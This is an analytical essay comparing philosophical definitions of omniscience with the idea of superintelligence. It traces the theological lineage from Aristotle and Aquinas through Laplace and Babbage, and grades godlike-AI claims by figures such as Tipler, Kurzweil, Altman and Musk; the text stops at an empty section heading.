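# Omniscient and godlike depictions of superintelligence and their theological lineage

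## What it would mean for a mind to know everything

Omniscience means knowing everything. Superintelligence means being far cleverer than humans across nearly the whole range of thinking, but a superintelligent mind may still miss a great deal. Philosophers and theologians developed the idea of omniscience mainly to describe God. The idea of superintelligence is about sixty years old and mostly concerns machines.

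People who write about advanced AI move easily from superintelligence to omniscience. They argue that a machine will outthink us, then describe it as knowing what we are about to do and what it will become. Optimists do this, and so do people who warn of catastrophe and religious writers who see the machine as a rival to God. Whether this does any harm depends on what "superintelligence" and "omniscience" mean, and both have fairly exact definitions.

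### Omniscience

The usual definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*, takes one line. For any knower S:

> S is omniscient if and only if, for every proposition p ...

An omniscient mind knows every true proposition. A proposition is what a sentence states, so an English sentence and its French translation state the same one. Because omniscience requires knowing every truth, a mind that doesn't know how many grains of rice are in your kitchen cupboard is not omniscient, whatever else it knows.

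Alvin Plantinga, William Lane Craig and other philosophers add a clause that S believes nothing false, since S might otherwise know every truth and believe some falsehoods as well. The clause changes little. Suppose S knows every truth but also believes some falsehood q. S then knows that "not q" is true. S also knows that "not q" is the denial of q, and knows that it knows this, because these are truths too. S would therefore have to believe q while knowing that q is false. If no mind can do that, the one-line definition already rules out false belief. The added clause could not replace that definition, because a stone has no beliefs and so believes nothing false.

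An infallible being not only holds no false beliefs but could not hold one. Peter van Inwagen includes infallibility in his account of omniscience, but a mind could have either property without the other. It might know every truth and still have been capable of error. A creature that could form beliefs only about simple sums, and could not get them wrong, would be infallible but know almost nothing.

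Essential omniscience is stronger still. A being has it if it is omniscient and could not have been otherwise, so it can be neither ignorant nor mistaken. Some philosophers think God would have to be essentially omniscient because, in J. N. Findlay's phrase, a being worthy of worship should not have its excellences "in some merely adventitious manner". The comparison between God and a machine fails here because a machine knows nothing until engineers build it and switch it on. Even if it came to know everything, it could have lacked that knowledge.

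Other philosophers weaken the definition. Richard Swinburne leaves out future free actions, so that God can be omniscient without knowing what you will freely choose tomorrow. Bruce Langtry lets God miss a truth as long as the gap does not come from a defect in God's own powers of knowing. Yujin Nagasawa would allow a perfect being to know less than everything if knowing everything would reduce its power or goodness. These forms of restricted omniscience have respectable motives. Swinburne wants to preserve human freedom, and others suspect that unrestricted omniscience is impossible. Patrick Grim has argued that there is no set of all truths for anyone to know. But once omniscience is restricted, "all-knowing" is uninformative until the speaker explains which truths the term covers.

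Knowing every proposition may also not amount to knowing everything. Norman Kretzmann raised this problem in 1966 with the example of Jones, a man in the hospital. If Jones has amnesia, he may know "I am in the hospital" without knowing that Jones is. If he is confused about both who and where he is, he may read in a newspaper that Jones is in the hospital without realizing that he himself is there. What Jones knows about himself therefore seems to differ from the proposition in the newspaper. Kretzmann held that only Jones can have this first-person knowledge, so an omniscient God would have to be Jones.

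Edward Wierenga replies by redefining omniscience in terms of perspectives, where a perspective is a person at a time. An omniscient being must know what is true from each perspective, but it must know things *from* a perspective only if that perspective is its own. God can then know that "I am in the hospital" is true for Jones on Tuesday without ever thinking "I am in the hospital". This looks like a reasonable repair, though under it someone else may know something in a way that an omniscient being does not.

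Finally, the definition leaves open whether the knower has all its knowledge in mind at once. Philosophers call knowledge occurrent when the knower is thinking of it and dispositional when the knower has it but isn't thinking of it. Aquinas held that God sees everything at once. The knowledge of a machine with a perfect archive and a perfect search function would be closer to dispositional.

### Superintelligence

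The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He did not try to predict how these would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good was already using religious language, half as a joke, when he wrote that man would probably "construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

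"Superintelligence" became the common word for such a thing with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, defined the term as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas.

Both definitions compare the machine with humans, and neither specifies truths that the machine must know. Good's definition is about activities, whereas omniscience is defined only by what a mind knows. The comparison with humans also leaves plenty of room for ignorance, since a machine could be better at physics than every physicist without knowing how much rice you own.

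Being many times smarter than humans is not the same as knowing everything. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Such a mind might find out nearly everything we wonder about, but if some truths are beyond the reach of any mind, or depend on evidence that no instrument can gather, it still would not know them.

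Since the autumn of 2026 the term has had a second, much weaker meaning in the United States. On September 29 President Donald Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the new term. On a plain reading that definition includes spam filters, since it covers any machine-based system that, for objectives people set, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

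The lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed out the next day that only the vocabulary had changed, not the statutes, though the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". But Representative Ted Lieu of California, whom Giella also quotes, said that Congress would reserve the term for a model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", which is the older sense.

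So "the department uses Super Intelligence" can be true even if the department has no system that can outthink a person. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, and the spelling is a fair guide to which sense a writer means. From here on, the word has the sense that Good and Bostrom gave it.

### Five grades of knowledge, and self-knowledge

A person who calls a machine all-knowing could mean any of several things.

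*Total omniscience* means knowing every truth, without exception. A mind that had it would know where you left your keys and what your neighbor dreamed last night.

*Restricted omniscience* is knowledge of every truth in some limited class. Ordinary people have it about small things. A waiter, for example, may know every price on the menu. At the other extreme, the class might be every truth that anyone could know.

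*Laplacean knowledge*, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is knowledge of the world's exact physical state and its laws, and therefore of its whole past and future. A pool player might know the position, speed and spin of every ball exactly enough to work out where each will stop. A mind with Laplacean knowledge could do the same for everything, including the player.

A claim of *relative efficiency* is different in kind, because it does not imply that the mind knows any particular truth. A mind is efficient relative to some group if it makes no error that the group could systematically predict in advance. The chess program on your phone may well make mistakes, but a casual player cannot pick them out, so the program is efficient relative to that player. An efficient mind can also be ignorant. If it gives even odds on a fair coin, it does not know how the coin will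 land, but nobody can improve on its forecast.

A system has *apparent omniscience* if it seems all-knowing to its users, whatever it actually knows. A quizmaster with the answers on cards has a mild form of it, because they seem to know more than they do.

These grades are ordered only roughly from strong to weak. The waiter's restricted omniscience is a much smaller achievement than efficiency relative to all of humanity, and a totally omniscient being that never spoke would not seem to know anything.

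*Complete self-knowledge* means knowing every truth about oneself, including all one's future states and choices. It is separate from the grades because it is defined by what the knowledge is about. Anyone who has made a choice they did not foresee lacks it. Total omniscience includes it, since knowing every truth includes knowing every truth about oneself. Laplacean knowledge also includes it, at least for the physical facts, if the knower is part of the physical world. Relative efficiency does not include it, and a mind could in principle know itself completely and know very little about anything else.

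The differences between the five grades show up when each is applied to the same sentence about a future AI, such as "The machine knows tonight whether Anna will quit her job tomorrow."

| If the machine has | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|
| Total omniscience | Yes, provided there is already a truth tonight about what Anna will do. |
| Restricted omniscience | It depends on the class. If the class leaves out future free actions, as Swinburne's does, and Anna quits freely, then no. |
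| Laplacean knowledge | Yes, by calculation, provided the laws of nature allow only one future. |
| Relative efficiency | Quite possibly not. The machine may put the chance at 80 percent and see her stay. But nobody in the group could have told beforehand that its forecasts lean one way. |
| Apparent omniscience | Nothing follows. Anna's manager believes that the machine knows. |

Suppose a writer gives good reasons to expect relative efficiency, then describes a machine that prevents every resignation. The machine would need a reliable answer about Anna and everyone like her, but the writer's reasons support only good odds. The writer has added a premise without stating it. Such a premise is a *hidden omniscience premise* if it assumes the machine knows more than any mind could and the conclusion fails without it.

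Giella reports that in December 2026 the word "superintelligence" still typically refers to something hypothetical. She quotes the White House as saying that existing AI systems do much more than imitate or automate separate pieces of human intelligence. Even this large claim is about what the systems can do, and it could be true of a system that is ignorant of many things.

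## How God's knowledge became a model for machines

More than two thousand years before anyone built a computer, philosophers were arguing about what a perfect mind would know. Aristotle held that it would know only itself. Later Greek, Muslim and Christian writers explained how it could also know the rest of the world, and in the nineteenth century two mathematicians added calculation to the idea.

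Two people may describe an all-knowing mind in the same words because one had read the other, or because there are only so many ways to describe it. A link between two texts is *documented borrowing* when the later author names the source. It is *likeness* when the only evidence is that the two accounts resemble each other. Some cases of likeness may be real borrowing, since ancient and medieval authors often did not name their sources, but the resemblance alone cannot prove it.

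### A mind that thinks about itself

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in *Metaphysics* (book XII, chapter 9) that the best possible mind would think only about itself, so that "its thinking is a thinking on thinking". A mind that thought about nothing would be no better than a man asleep. A mind with only the capacity to think would depend on something else, and would presumably find continuous thought tiring. What the mind thinks about also matters, because anyone can think about the worst thing in the world, and some things are "better not to see than to see". Nor can the best mind move from one object to another, since any change from the best is a change for the worse.

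Aristotle saw the obvious objection that knowledge is normally of something other than itself, and that we notice our own knowing only in passing. He replied that knowledge and its object can be the same where no matter is involved. A geometer who understands the definition of a triangle already has what geometry studies, and doesn't need a wooden triangle.

This suggests that Aristotle's god is too good to know about most things, rather than omniscient. Scholars disagree about how much it does know. *The "thinking of thinking"* rejects the common reading that this god is simply aware of itself, because thinking must have some intelligible content, and a self that consisted only of self-contemplation would have none.

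Some six centuries later Plotinus, in the *Enneads*, asked what it takes to know oneself. He argued that if one part of a mind watches another, the watching part does not see itself, so the mind as a whole lacks self-knowledge. He concluded that the knower, the act of knowing and the thing known must be one. He also ruled out knowledge by copy, since a mind that held only representations of reality would have "a transcript" instead of the truth.

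A divine Intellect meets this standard because it is identical with everything it knows. It does not need to reason, whereas a human soul sees a man, searches its memory and says "Socrates". Plotinus placed the One, the source of everything, above Intellect. The One does not know itself, because even silent self-knowledge involves a knower and a known, and the One has no such division. He thought that self-knowledge belongs to a being that "needs itself and therefore needs to know itself".

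Plotinus does not name Aristotle in this argument, so the text alone shows only a resemblance. But Porphyry, his pupil and editor, provides good outside evidence of a link. He wrote that the *Enneads* contain a great deal of Aristotle's *Metaphysics* in condensed form.

### The future, the particular and the perfect

A mind that knows itself may still not know whether you will go for a walk tomorrow. If God already knows that you will, it seems you can't stay home. Boethius, a Roman statesman, took up this problem in *The Consolation of Philosophy*, which he wrote in prison around 524.

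Boethius's solution was that God, being eternal, sees all times as present instead of looking ahead, which is why he preferred the word "providence" to "prevision". The Matheson Trust's *The Consolation of Philosophy* gives his definition of eternity as "the entire and perfect possession of endless life at a single instant". He also held that God's seeing does not force anything to happen. *Eternity and Vision in Boethius* quotes his comparison with a person who sees a man walking and the sun rising at the same moment. The sun had to rise and the man did not have to walk, and watching them changes neither fact. This solution applies only to a knower outside time, so it does not extend to a machine, which has to forecast.

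Boethius names Aristotle in the same chapter, but *Commentary Cons. Phil. Book 5 Prosa 6* traces the reference to *On the Heavens*. The borrowed point is about how long the world has existed, not about a mind that thinks itself. Plotinus's school influenced him more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anicius Manlius Severinus Boethius*, his writings drew extensively on Porphyry and other Greek Neoplatonists.

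The Persian philosopher Avicenna (980–1037) thought that God could not change, and that God would change if his knowledge followed an eclipse as it approached, happened and ended. He therefore held that God knows particular things "in a universal way". An astronomer who understood every motion of the heavens could know that an eclipse of a specific kind follows another after a specific interval. That knowledge would be the same before, during and after the eclipse, but the astronomer could not tell from it whether the eclipse was happening *now*. This raises the same problem for omniscience as Jones's "I am in the hospital".

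The theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) thought that this left God ignorant. *Can God know particulars?* quotes his verdict, "out-and-out unbelief", and his reply that not even the weight of an atom escapes God. Scholars still disagree over what Avicenna meant, and Zadyousefi (2023), in *Adamson, Avicenna and God’s knowledge of particulars*, calls the phrase about knowing universally a black box. Avicenna's borrowing from earlier philosophers is documented, though only in general terms. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *AVICENNA iv. Metaphysics* describes the components of his system as largely Aristotelian and Neoplatonic, and quotes his boast that he had left out nothing in "the books of the ancients".

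Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109) contributed a method for deriving God's attributes from a definition, without observing God. In the *Proslogion* he defines God as that than which nothing greater can be thought, and infers that God is whatever it is better to be than not to be. It is better to be wise than not wise, so God is wise, and without limit. Anselm acknowledged his debt to Augustine in an earlier work, the *Monologion*.

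The method fails for machines, since a machine doesn't necessarily have every ability that would make it better. A writer who imagines the greatest conceivable intellect and then predicts that an AI will have its powers uses Anselm's conclusion without the definition that supported it.

### Aquinas: knowing the world by knowing oneself

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) gives the fullest account of God's knowledge in the sixteen articles of question 14 in the first part of *Summa Theologiae*. He starts with God's knowledge of himself and derives the rest of God's knowledge from it.

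A human mind starts out able to know things but has to acquire the knowledge. To know a stone, it has to take in some likeness of the stone. Aquinas's God has no unrealized abilities, so he needs nothing from outside himself in order to know. He knows himself through himself, and in him the mind, its act of knowing and the object it knows are the same thing.

Aquinas also makes the stronger claim that God *comprehends* himself. To comprehend something is to know it as well as it can be known. A student who accepts a theorem on merely probable grounds does not comprehend it until he has followed the proof. Aquinas argues that God's power to know is as great as his being, so nothing in God is hidden from him.

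One objection is that this leads to an infinite regress. If God's understanding is what he understands, then he understands that he understands, and so on without end. Aquinas answers that God's understanding is a single act, identical with his being, so there is no series of further acts. In the same article, he cites book XII of Aristotle's *Metaphysics* for the claim that if God's thinking were something other than God, something else would be making God perfect.

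From self-knowledge Aquinas gets to everything else in a few steps:

1. God knows himself perfectly.
2. To know a thing perfectly, one must know its power perfectly.
3. To know a power perfectly, one must know everything it extends to.
4. God's power extends to everything, because God is the first cause of all things.
5. So God knows everything.

Like Aristotle's God, Aquinas's God looks only at himself, in a sense, but he also understands what he makes, because a creator who fully understands himself understands his creation. Aquinas compares this to seeing a man in a mirror. Aristotle does not make this argument in his chapter on divine thought.

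Aquinas argued that God knows how things differ as well as what they share, because God causes both. Some writers had said that the center of a circle, if it knew itself, would know every line drawn from it. Aquinas thought the example too weak, because the lines also differ in position, which the center alone does not determine.

Aquinas needed a further argument to explain how God knows individuals. He reports the view that God knows them in the way that an astrologer who knows all the movements of the heavens can foretell every eclipse. He objects that no collection of general features, such as being white or being the son of Sophroniscus, is enough to identify Socrates as this particular man. Aquinas argues that matter makes Socrates an individual, and that God knows him because God's power extends to matter too. A human craftsman supplies only a thing's form, but if he made the whole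 thing, he would know it as an individual in the same way. Aquinas doesn't say whose view he is rejecting, so the link to Avicenna in this text rests on resemblance, though the eclipse example makes coincidence hard to believe.

God's knowledge also involves no reasoning. We think of one thing after another and work from premises to new conclusions. Aquinas's God does neither, and sees every effect in its cause. He knows every statement that anyone could form, but he does not know things by forming statements. The modern definition of omniscience as knowledge of every true proposition therefore describes what Aquinas's God knows better than how he knows it.

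According to Aquinas, God's knowledge, joined to his will, causes natural things, and those things cause our knowledge. Similarly, a builder's idea of a house comes before the house and helps to produce it, while the rest of us learn about the house by looking at it. A machine that learns from data resembles us rather than God in this respect, because its knowledge comes from things that already exist.

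Aquinas's account of how God knows the future follows Boethius, whose definition of eternity he discusses in question 10. He compares God to someone on a height who sees the whole road at once, while a traveler on the road cannot see the people coming behind him. If an event could go either way, someone who lacks that view and knows the event only through its causes "has merely a conjectural knowledge of it".

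His reasoning also sometimes sounds like Anselm's. He argues that God must know individuals because knowing them is a perfection in us, and elsewhere in the question he appeals to the rule that "whatever is the more excellent must be attributed to God". He does not mention Anselm there, so this is only a resemblance.

The order of the articles shows why self-knowledge comes first in this tradition. If God had to learn about the world from the world, created things would improve God's mind, and God would depend on them. Self-knowledge is the only kind that needs no outside source. For Aquinas, God also knows everything else through self-knowledge, so a gap in it would affect all of God's knowledge.

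Aquinas held that God knows all other things by knowing himself. There is no reason to expect a machine's knowledge to begin with self-knowledge. It might know a great deal about proteins and very little about itself. When people say that a future AI will know everything, "itself included", they treat as an addition the self-knowledge that Aquinas's account started from.

### Laplace replaces the creator with a calculator

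In 1814 the French mathematician Laplace, in *A philosophical essay on probabilities*, described an all-knowing mind that had created nothing. If it knew all the forces in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and could analyze these data, it could describe the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in one formula. To it "nothing would be uncertain", and the future, like the past, would be present to its eyes.

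Laplace introduced this intellect to explain what probability is. He argued that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that the only difference comes from our ignorance. We use probabilities because we lack that intellect's knowledge. He took his evidence from astronomy. People had once seen comets as signs of heaven's anger, and the comet of 1456 had terrified Europe. Edmond Halley then recognized that the comets seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and the comet returned.

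A future "present to its eyes" sounds much like Boethius, but Laplace mentions neither him nor any other theologian in the passage, so the link is one of resemblance. Laplace does credit Leibniz, but only for the remark that a choice without a cause would be blind chance. The Information Philosopher's *Pierre-Simon, Marquis de Laplace* goes further and describes the intellect itself as an extension of an idea of Leibniz's, which may be right.

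Laplace's intellect resembles Boethius's God, but it works out the future from the present, whereas Boethius's God sees the future directly. By Aquinas's standard this would be conjecture, unless the causes allow only one outcome. Laplace held that they do, and that even "the freest will" cannot act without a motive that determines it. The intellect he imagined therefore depends on the determinism that Boethius and Aquinas had tried to keep out of human choices. Laplace does not say whether it knows itself, and whether physics would permit such an intellect is a separate question.

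The intellect Laplace described was easier to imagine building toward than Aquinas's God. He wrote that human science tends continually toward this intellect while remaining "infinitely removed" from it. In his account, science advances through more observation and better mathematics, and a machine can help with both.

### Babbage's engine and its maker

Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators in England, brought theology back. The Earl of Bridgewater had left £8,000 for books on the power, wisdom and goodness of God, and eight authors received commissions. One of them, William Whewell, wrote that mathematicians had no special authority on how God governs the universe. This annoyed Babbage, so he wrote a ninth book without a commission.

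In *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837), Babbage asked his readers to imagine sitting in front of his calculating engine. A wheel shows 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 100,000,001. By then anyone would be certain of the rule. But the next number is 100,010,002, followed by 100,030,003 and 100,060,004. The numbers now exceed the expected ones by 10,000 times 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, which are the triangular numbers. After 2,761 terms this rule also fails, and another takes over. Nobody has touched the machine, and every change follows from the way its maker set it at the start.

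A second engine might show the same numbers, but only because its maker adjusts it before each change. Babbage was sure readers would think the first maker more skillful. In the same way, he argued, a God who foresaw the rise and extinction of every species and provided for them all in one law would have greater knowledge than one who kept stepping in. He treated miracles similarly. An engine could print square numbers for thousands of years with a single exception, which its maker had arranged and could announce in advance.

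The machine in this argument stands for the universe and has no foresight of its own, while its maker stands for God. The publisher's description of a modern reprint of Babbage likewise calls God "the divine programmer of the universe". Later enthusiasts such as Frank Tipler and Ray Kurzweil attributed godlike powers to the machine instead.

Babbage's experience somewhat weakens the comparison. He admitted that mathematics could not yet predict when the engine's more distant rules would take effect, and that the engine could do more than he had had time to study. A person can choose a setting that determines an outcome without knowing what that outcome will be. So the engine is a better illustration of a world fixed in advance than of a maker who knows what is coming.

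Babbage borrowed openly from Laplace, reprinting his passage about the all-knowing intellect in French and under Laplace's name. He applied the idea to the air. Every spoken word sets the air moving, and he reckoned that within twenty hours every atom of the atmosphere takes up some of the altered motion. Because a being with unlimited mathematical ability could trace all of this motion, Babbage called the air "one vast library" of everything anyone has ever said. He thought the sea and the earth keep the same kind of record of what people do. He imagined that on the day of judgment this record would be enough to convict a slave trader who had thrown a captive overboard, without any living witness.

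Yet Babbage thought that this calculating being, despite its Laplacean knowledge of every atom, knew far less than God and ranked "immeasurably below even our conception of infinite intelligence".

Babbage acknowledged that we form our conception of God by imagining the best human faculties without limit, and that in doing so we are liable to give God our own imperfections. His conclusion describes the book as an attempt "faintly to embody the human conception of the Almighty mind". His method resembles Anselm's, though the resemblance does not show that Anselm influenced him. I. J. Good also began from human faculties, but his definition of an ultraintelligent machine falls well short of infinite ability.

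### Divine attributes and their AI counterparts

Theologians gave God many attributes besides knowledge, and most of them now have a counterpart in talk about AI. Two study guides cover Aquinas's treatment of several. *Summa Theologiae 1, qq. 2-13* covers God's presence in things and God's oneness, and *Summa Theologiae 1, qq. 14-26* covers providence and power. Unless an author names a theological source, these pairings show only a resemblance.

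"Self-causation" fits classical theology badly, because Aquinas denied that anything could cause itself and called God uncaused. God's incomprehensibility is Catholic dogma, but according to the Catholic Treasury Network, the Church has never defined what it consists in.

| Attribute | Classical doctrine of God | AI counterpart | Chief difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | God knows all things by knowing himself as their cause. | An AI that knows or predicts everything | The machine has to get its knowledge from a world it did not make. |
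| Self-knowledge | God's mind, its act and its object are one. | An AI that fully understands its own workings | The machine would use a description of itself, which is what Plotinus called a transcript. |
| Omnipotence | God can do anything that involves no contradiction. | An AI that can achieve any goal | The machine must work within physical laws, with the matter and energy available. |
| Omnipresence | God is wholly present to everything, and keeps it in existence. | An AI that runs on devices everywhere | A network has different parts in different places, and the places would exist without it. |
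| Unity | There is one God, and there could not be another. | A single dominant AI | Its dominance is an outcome of competition or design, and a rival remains possible. |
| Self-causation | God depends on no cause. | An AI that improves itself | Somebody built the first version. |
| Incomprehensibility | No created mind can fully grasp an infinite God. | An AI whose reasoning people cannot follow | The machine is finite, and better tools might make it easier to understand. |
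| Providence | God foresees all things and directs them to a good end. | An AI that runs an economy or a society | Nothing guarantees that the machine's aims are good. |
| Judgment | God judges each person with full knowledge and by right. | An AI that scores or sentences people | The machine's records may be wrong, and its authority comes from the people who use it. |

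## Optimists who expect a godlike machine

Boethius and Aquinas wrote about an all-knowing God who had always existed. Some physicists, inventors and company founders expect engineers to build an all-knowing machine, or something close enough that they call it a "god".

The optimists' case is stronger than the label suggests. Knowledge has grown for centuries, and nobody has found a limit to it. Ignorance also causes a great deal of suffering. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch goes further and attributes all evils to insufficient knowledge. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The cure depended on knowledge that people did not yet have when he died.

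Machines might make discoveries much faster than people. A good biologist takes decades to train, and nobody can copy her. Amodei estimates in his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), that the computers used to train a powerful AI could later run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

This is a good argument for expecting many discoveries, but not for expecting omniscience. If knowledge has no limit, no mind can ever finish learning. Deutsch's title makes the same point, that however much we know, we will still be at the beginning. A writer who expects a machine to know everything, or nearly everything, needs a further argument.

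### Tipler's computer at the end of time

In *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, presents the existence of an omnipresent, omniscient and omnipotent God as a testable theory in physics. In his theory, life and its computers become this God at the last moment of time, once they have spread through the whole universe.

Tipler assumes that life can go on forever and asks what the universe would have to be like. He defines life as information that natural selection preserves, and a person as a computer program that can pass for human in conversation. Living forever then means that information processing continues until the end of time, the total amount processed is infinite, and the amount stored grows without limit. He requires storage to grow because a computer with a fixed memory would eventually repeat the same thoughts.

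Storing information irreversibly costs energy, and it costs more when the surroundings are hotter. If P is the power used and T the temperature, an infinite amount of processing requires

∫ (P/T) dt = ∞

A universe that expands forever can meet this condition, because processing each bit takes less energy as the universe cools. But life there would spread so thin that its distant parts could no longer signal to each other. Tipler therefore needs a closed universe, one that stops expanding and collapses. The collapse heats everything without limit, but it goes faster in some directions than in others, and the resulting temperature differences supply enough energy. The collapse takes a finite time, but a mind that kept speeding up could still fit infinitely many thoughts into it.

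In most collapsing universes, regions would lose contact with one another. Tipler's theory requires the rare kind in which every place stays in contact until all of history converges on a single point. He calls it the Omega Point, a name he took from the Jesuit paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. By then life must fill the universe and control all its energy, which Tipler equates with omnipresence and omnipotence. Since the stored information is infinite, he also calls the Omega Point omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that can be known about the physical universe "(and hence about itself)".

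This is restricted omniscience, and it reverses Aquinas's order, since the Omega Point knows itself because it knows the world.

Infinite storage does not imply omniscience, because an infinite store can still leave things out, as a list of all the even numbers leaves out the odd ones. Tipler argues more convincingly that light from everyone who ever lived would arrive at the final point, where the life around it could read whatever the light still carried. He compares this view of all history at once with Aquinas's description of eternity. At least that comparison is a documented theological borrowing, although Tipler says that his key concepts come from cosmology and computer science.

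To his credit, Tipler made predictions that could fail, the first being that the universe is closed. In 1998 astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) treats this as a serious problem for his theory. It quotes the cosmologist George Ellis, who called Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* a "masterpiece of pseudoscience", and also notes that Deutsch thought the core of the argument worth reconstructing.

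Tipler still defends the Omega Point. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024), that he had expected the acceleration to come while the universe was contracting, and called this "The worst mistake of my life!" He now thinks he can derive the Omega Point from known laws instead of assuming that life survives. In *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), he had already argued that physics requires life to last until the end of time. He told Horgan that if a black hole evaporated completely, it would violate unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that information is never destroyed. Black holes evaporate slowly, but a universe that expanded forever would give them all time to finish, so he concludes that the universe must end first.

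The first step is the doubtful one, because many physicists think that information escapes from a black hole as it evaporates, in which case the universe doesn't have to end. Tipler means all of this as a forecast, but for a very distant future. In his 1989 paper, he says a closed universe would last at least another 100 billion years.

### Kurzweil and de Garis

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He thought the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. After that, he expected intelligence to spread outward and turn ordinary matter into computers until the universe "wakes up".

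Kurzweil wrote that evolution keeps producing more knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and that the monotheistic religions describe God as having the same qualities without limit. He concluded that evolution moves toward God but never arrives. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so it never gets any closer to infinity. Laplace had said much the same about human science approaching his all-knowing intellect. Kurzweil's "God" is therefore a figure of speech for the direction in which evolution moves. The mind he predicts for any given date is enormously better than ours, but it would have at most relative efficiency.

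Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, was bolder in *The Artilect War* (2005), where he used arithmetic to argue that an "artilect", or artificial intellect, could be godlike. An object the size of an apple has roughly 10^25 atoms. If every atom held one bit and could switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the object could perform about 10^40 switches a second, a trillion trillion times de Garis's estimate of about 10^16 for the human brain.

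Switching speed alone does not give a machine facts it has never observed. De Garis forecasts a machine that outthinks us beyond comparison, which again suggests relative efficiency. He is also an odd sort of optimist, since he wrote that the thought of building such creatures fills him with "religious awe", yet he expects a war over whether to build them that would kill billions.

### What company founders have said

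A remark to a reporter or to shareholders comes with less reasoning than this, so readers have to rely partly on the occasion to interpret it.

Writers about Google often quote its co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that the perfect search engine would be "like the mind of God". They seldom say where or when he said this, and the remark's first publication is hard to trace. The comparison is best read as a figure of speech, because Brin was talking about a machine that retrieves what people have recorded, and even a perfect one would be omniscient only about the written record.

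In November 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the *Financial Times* that ChatGPT and the company's other offerings were only channels to a single product, "magic intelligence in the sky". He was describing how the product would feel to customers, who would ask a question and receive an answer from somewhere overhead, so that it would appear omniscient. The phrase was also a sales pitch, and the same article reported that he hoped to raise more money from Microsoft.

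Masayoshi Son, the founder of the investment company SoftBank, told a SoftBank conference in October 2023 that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined within a decade. In June 2024 he told shareholders to expect a superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a human, also within ten years. Either number would be hard to confirm or refute, because intelligence has no agreed unit and an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. Son was giving a dated forecast, but he was also promoting his company, which invests heavily in AI and controls the chip designer Arm. Even if he is right, his machine need only be efficient relative to humans, which doesn't require omniscience.

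Elon Musk's remark about worship comes from the first episode of *God Coded*, a Tablet Studios podcast, which appeared on December 1, 2026. Giatti, in *Were humans created in God's image?*, identifies the host as Liel Leibovitz, who asked whether people were treating AI as an idol. According to InfoVaticana's *«Hay buena probabilidad» de que hayamos sido creados a imagen de Dios* (2026), Musk answered that if they weren't yet, they probably would be. He said somebody would inevitably worship a superintelligence, because people worship practically anything and it would seem more or less divine. He also told an old joke in which researchers ask smarter and smarter machines whether God exists, until one replies that now he does. Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954) has the same punch line.

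Musk's forecast was about worshippers, so it could come true even of a fairly stupid machine. It requires only apparent omniscience. He used "gods" even more loosely elsewhere in the interview. According to IBTimes UK's *To Optimus, We Are the Gods* (2026), he compared people to gods in relation to Optimus, the humanoid robot that his company Tesla is developing. "God" in this sense means only a maker, since Tesla's engineers do not know everything.

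Musk's claims about AI's ability are separate and larger. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* reports that he expects digital intelligence to exceed all of humanity's by several orders of magnitude, and that he compared our position to that of small groups of chimpanzees under observation. He also wanted to preserve humanity as a safeguard in case digital systems prove vulnerable, a precaution that fits poorly with the idea of AI as a god. In July 2026 he had told *The Economist* that AI computing would pass the sum of human intelligence within five years, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). That comparison is flawed because it measures hardware against thinking, as de Garis's arithmetic also does.

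| Speaker | Grade the words support | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Tipler | Restricted omniscience | Forecast |
| Kurzweil | Relative efficiency | Forecast, with "God" as a figure of speech |
| De Garis | Relative efficiency | Forecast |
| Brin | Restricted omniscience | Figure of speech |
| Altman | Apparent omniscience | Sales pitch |
| Son | Relative efficiency | Sales pitch with a dated forecast |
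| Musk, on worship | Apparent omniscience | Forecast about people |

Nobody in the table claims that a machine would know everything, and only Tipler argues at any length that it would know everything in some very large class.

### An optimist's list of limits

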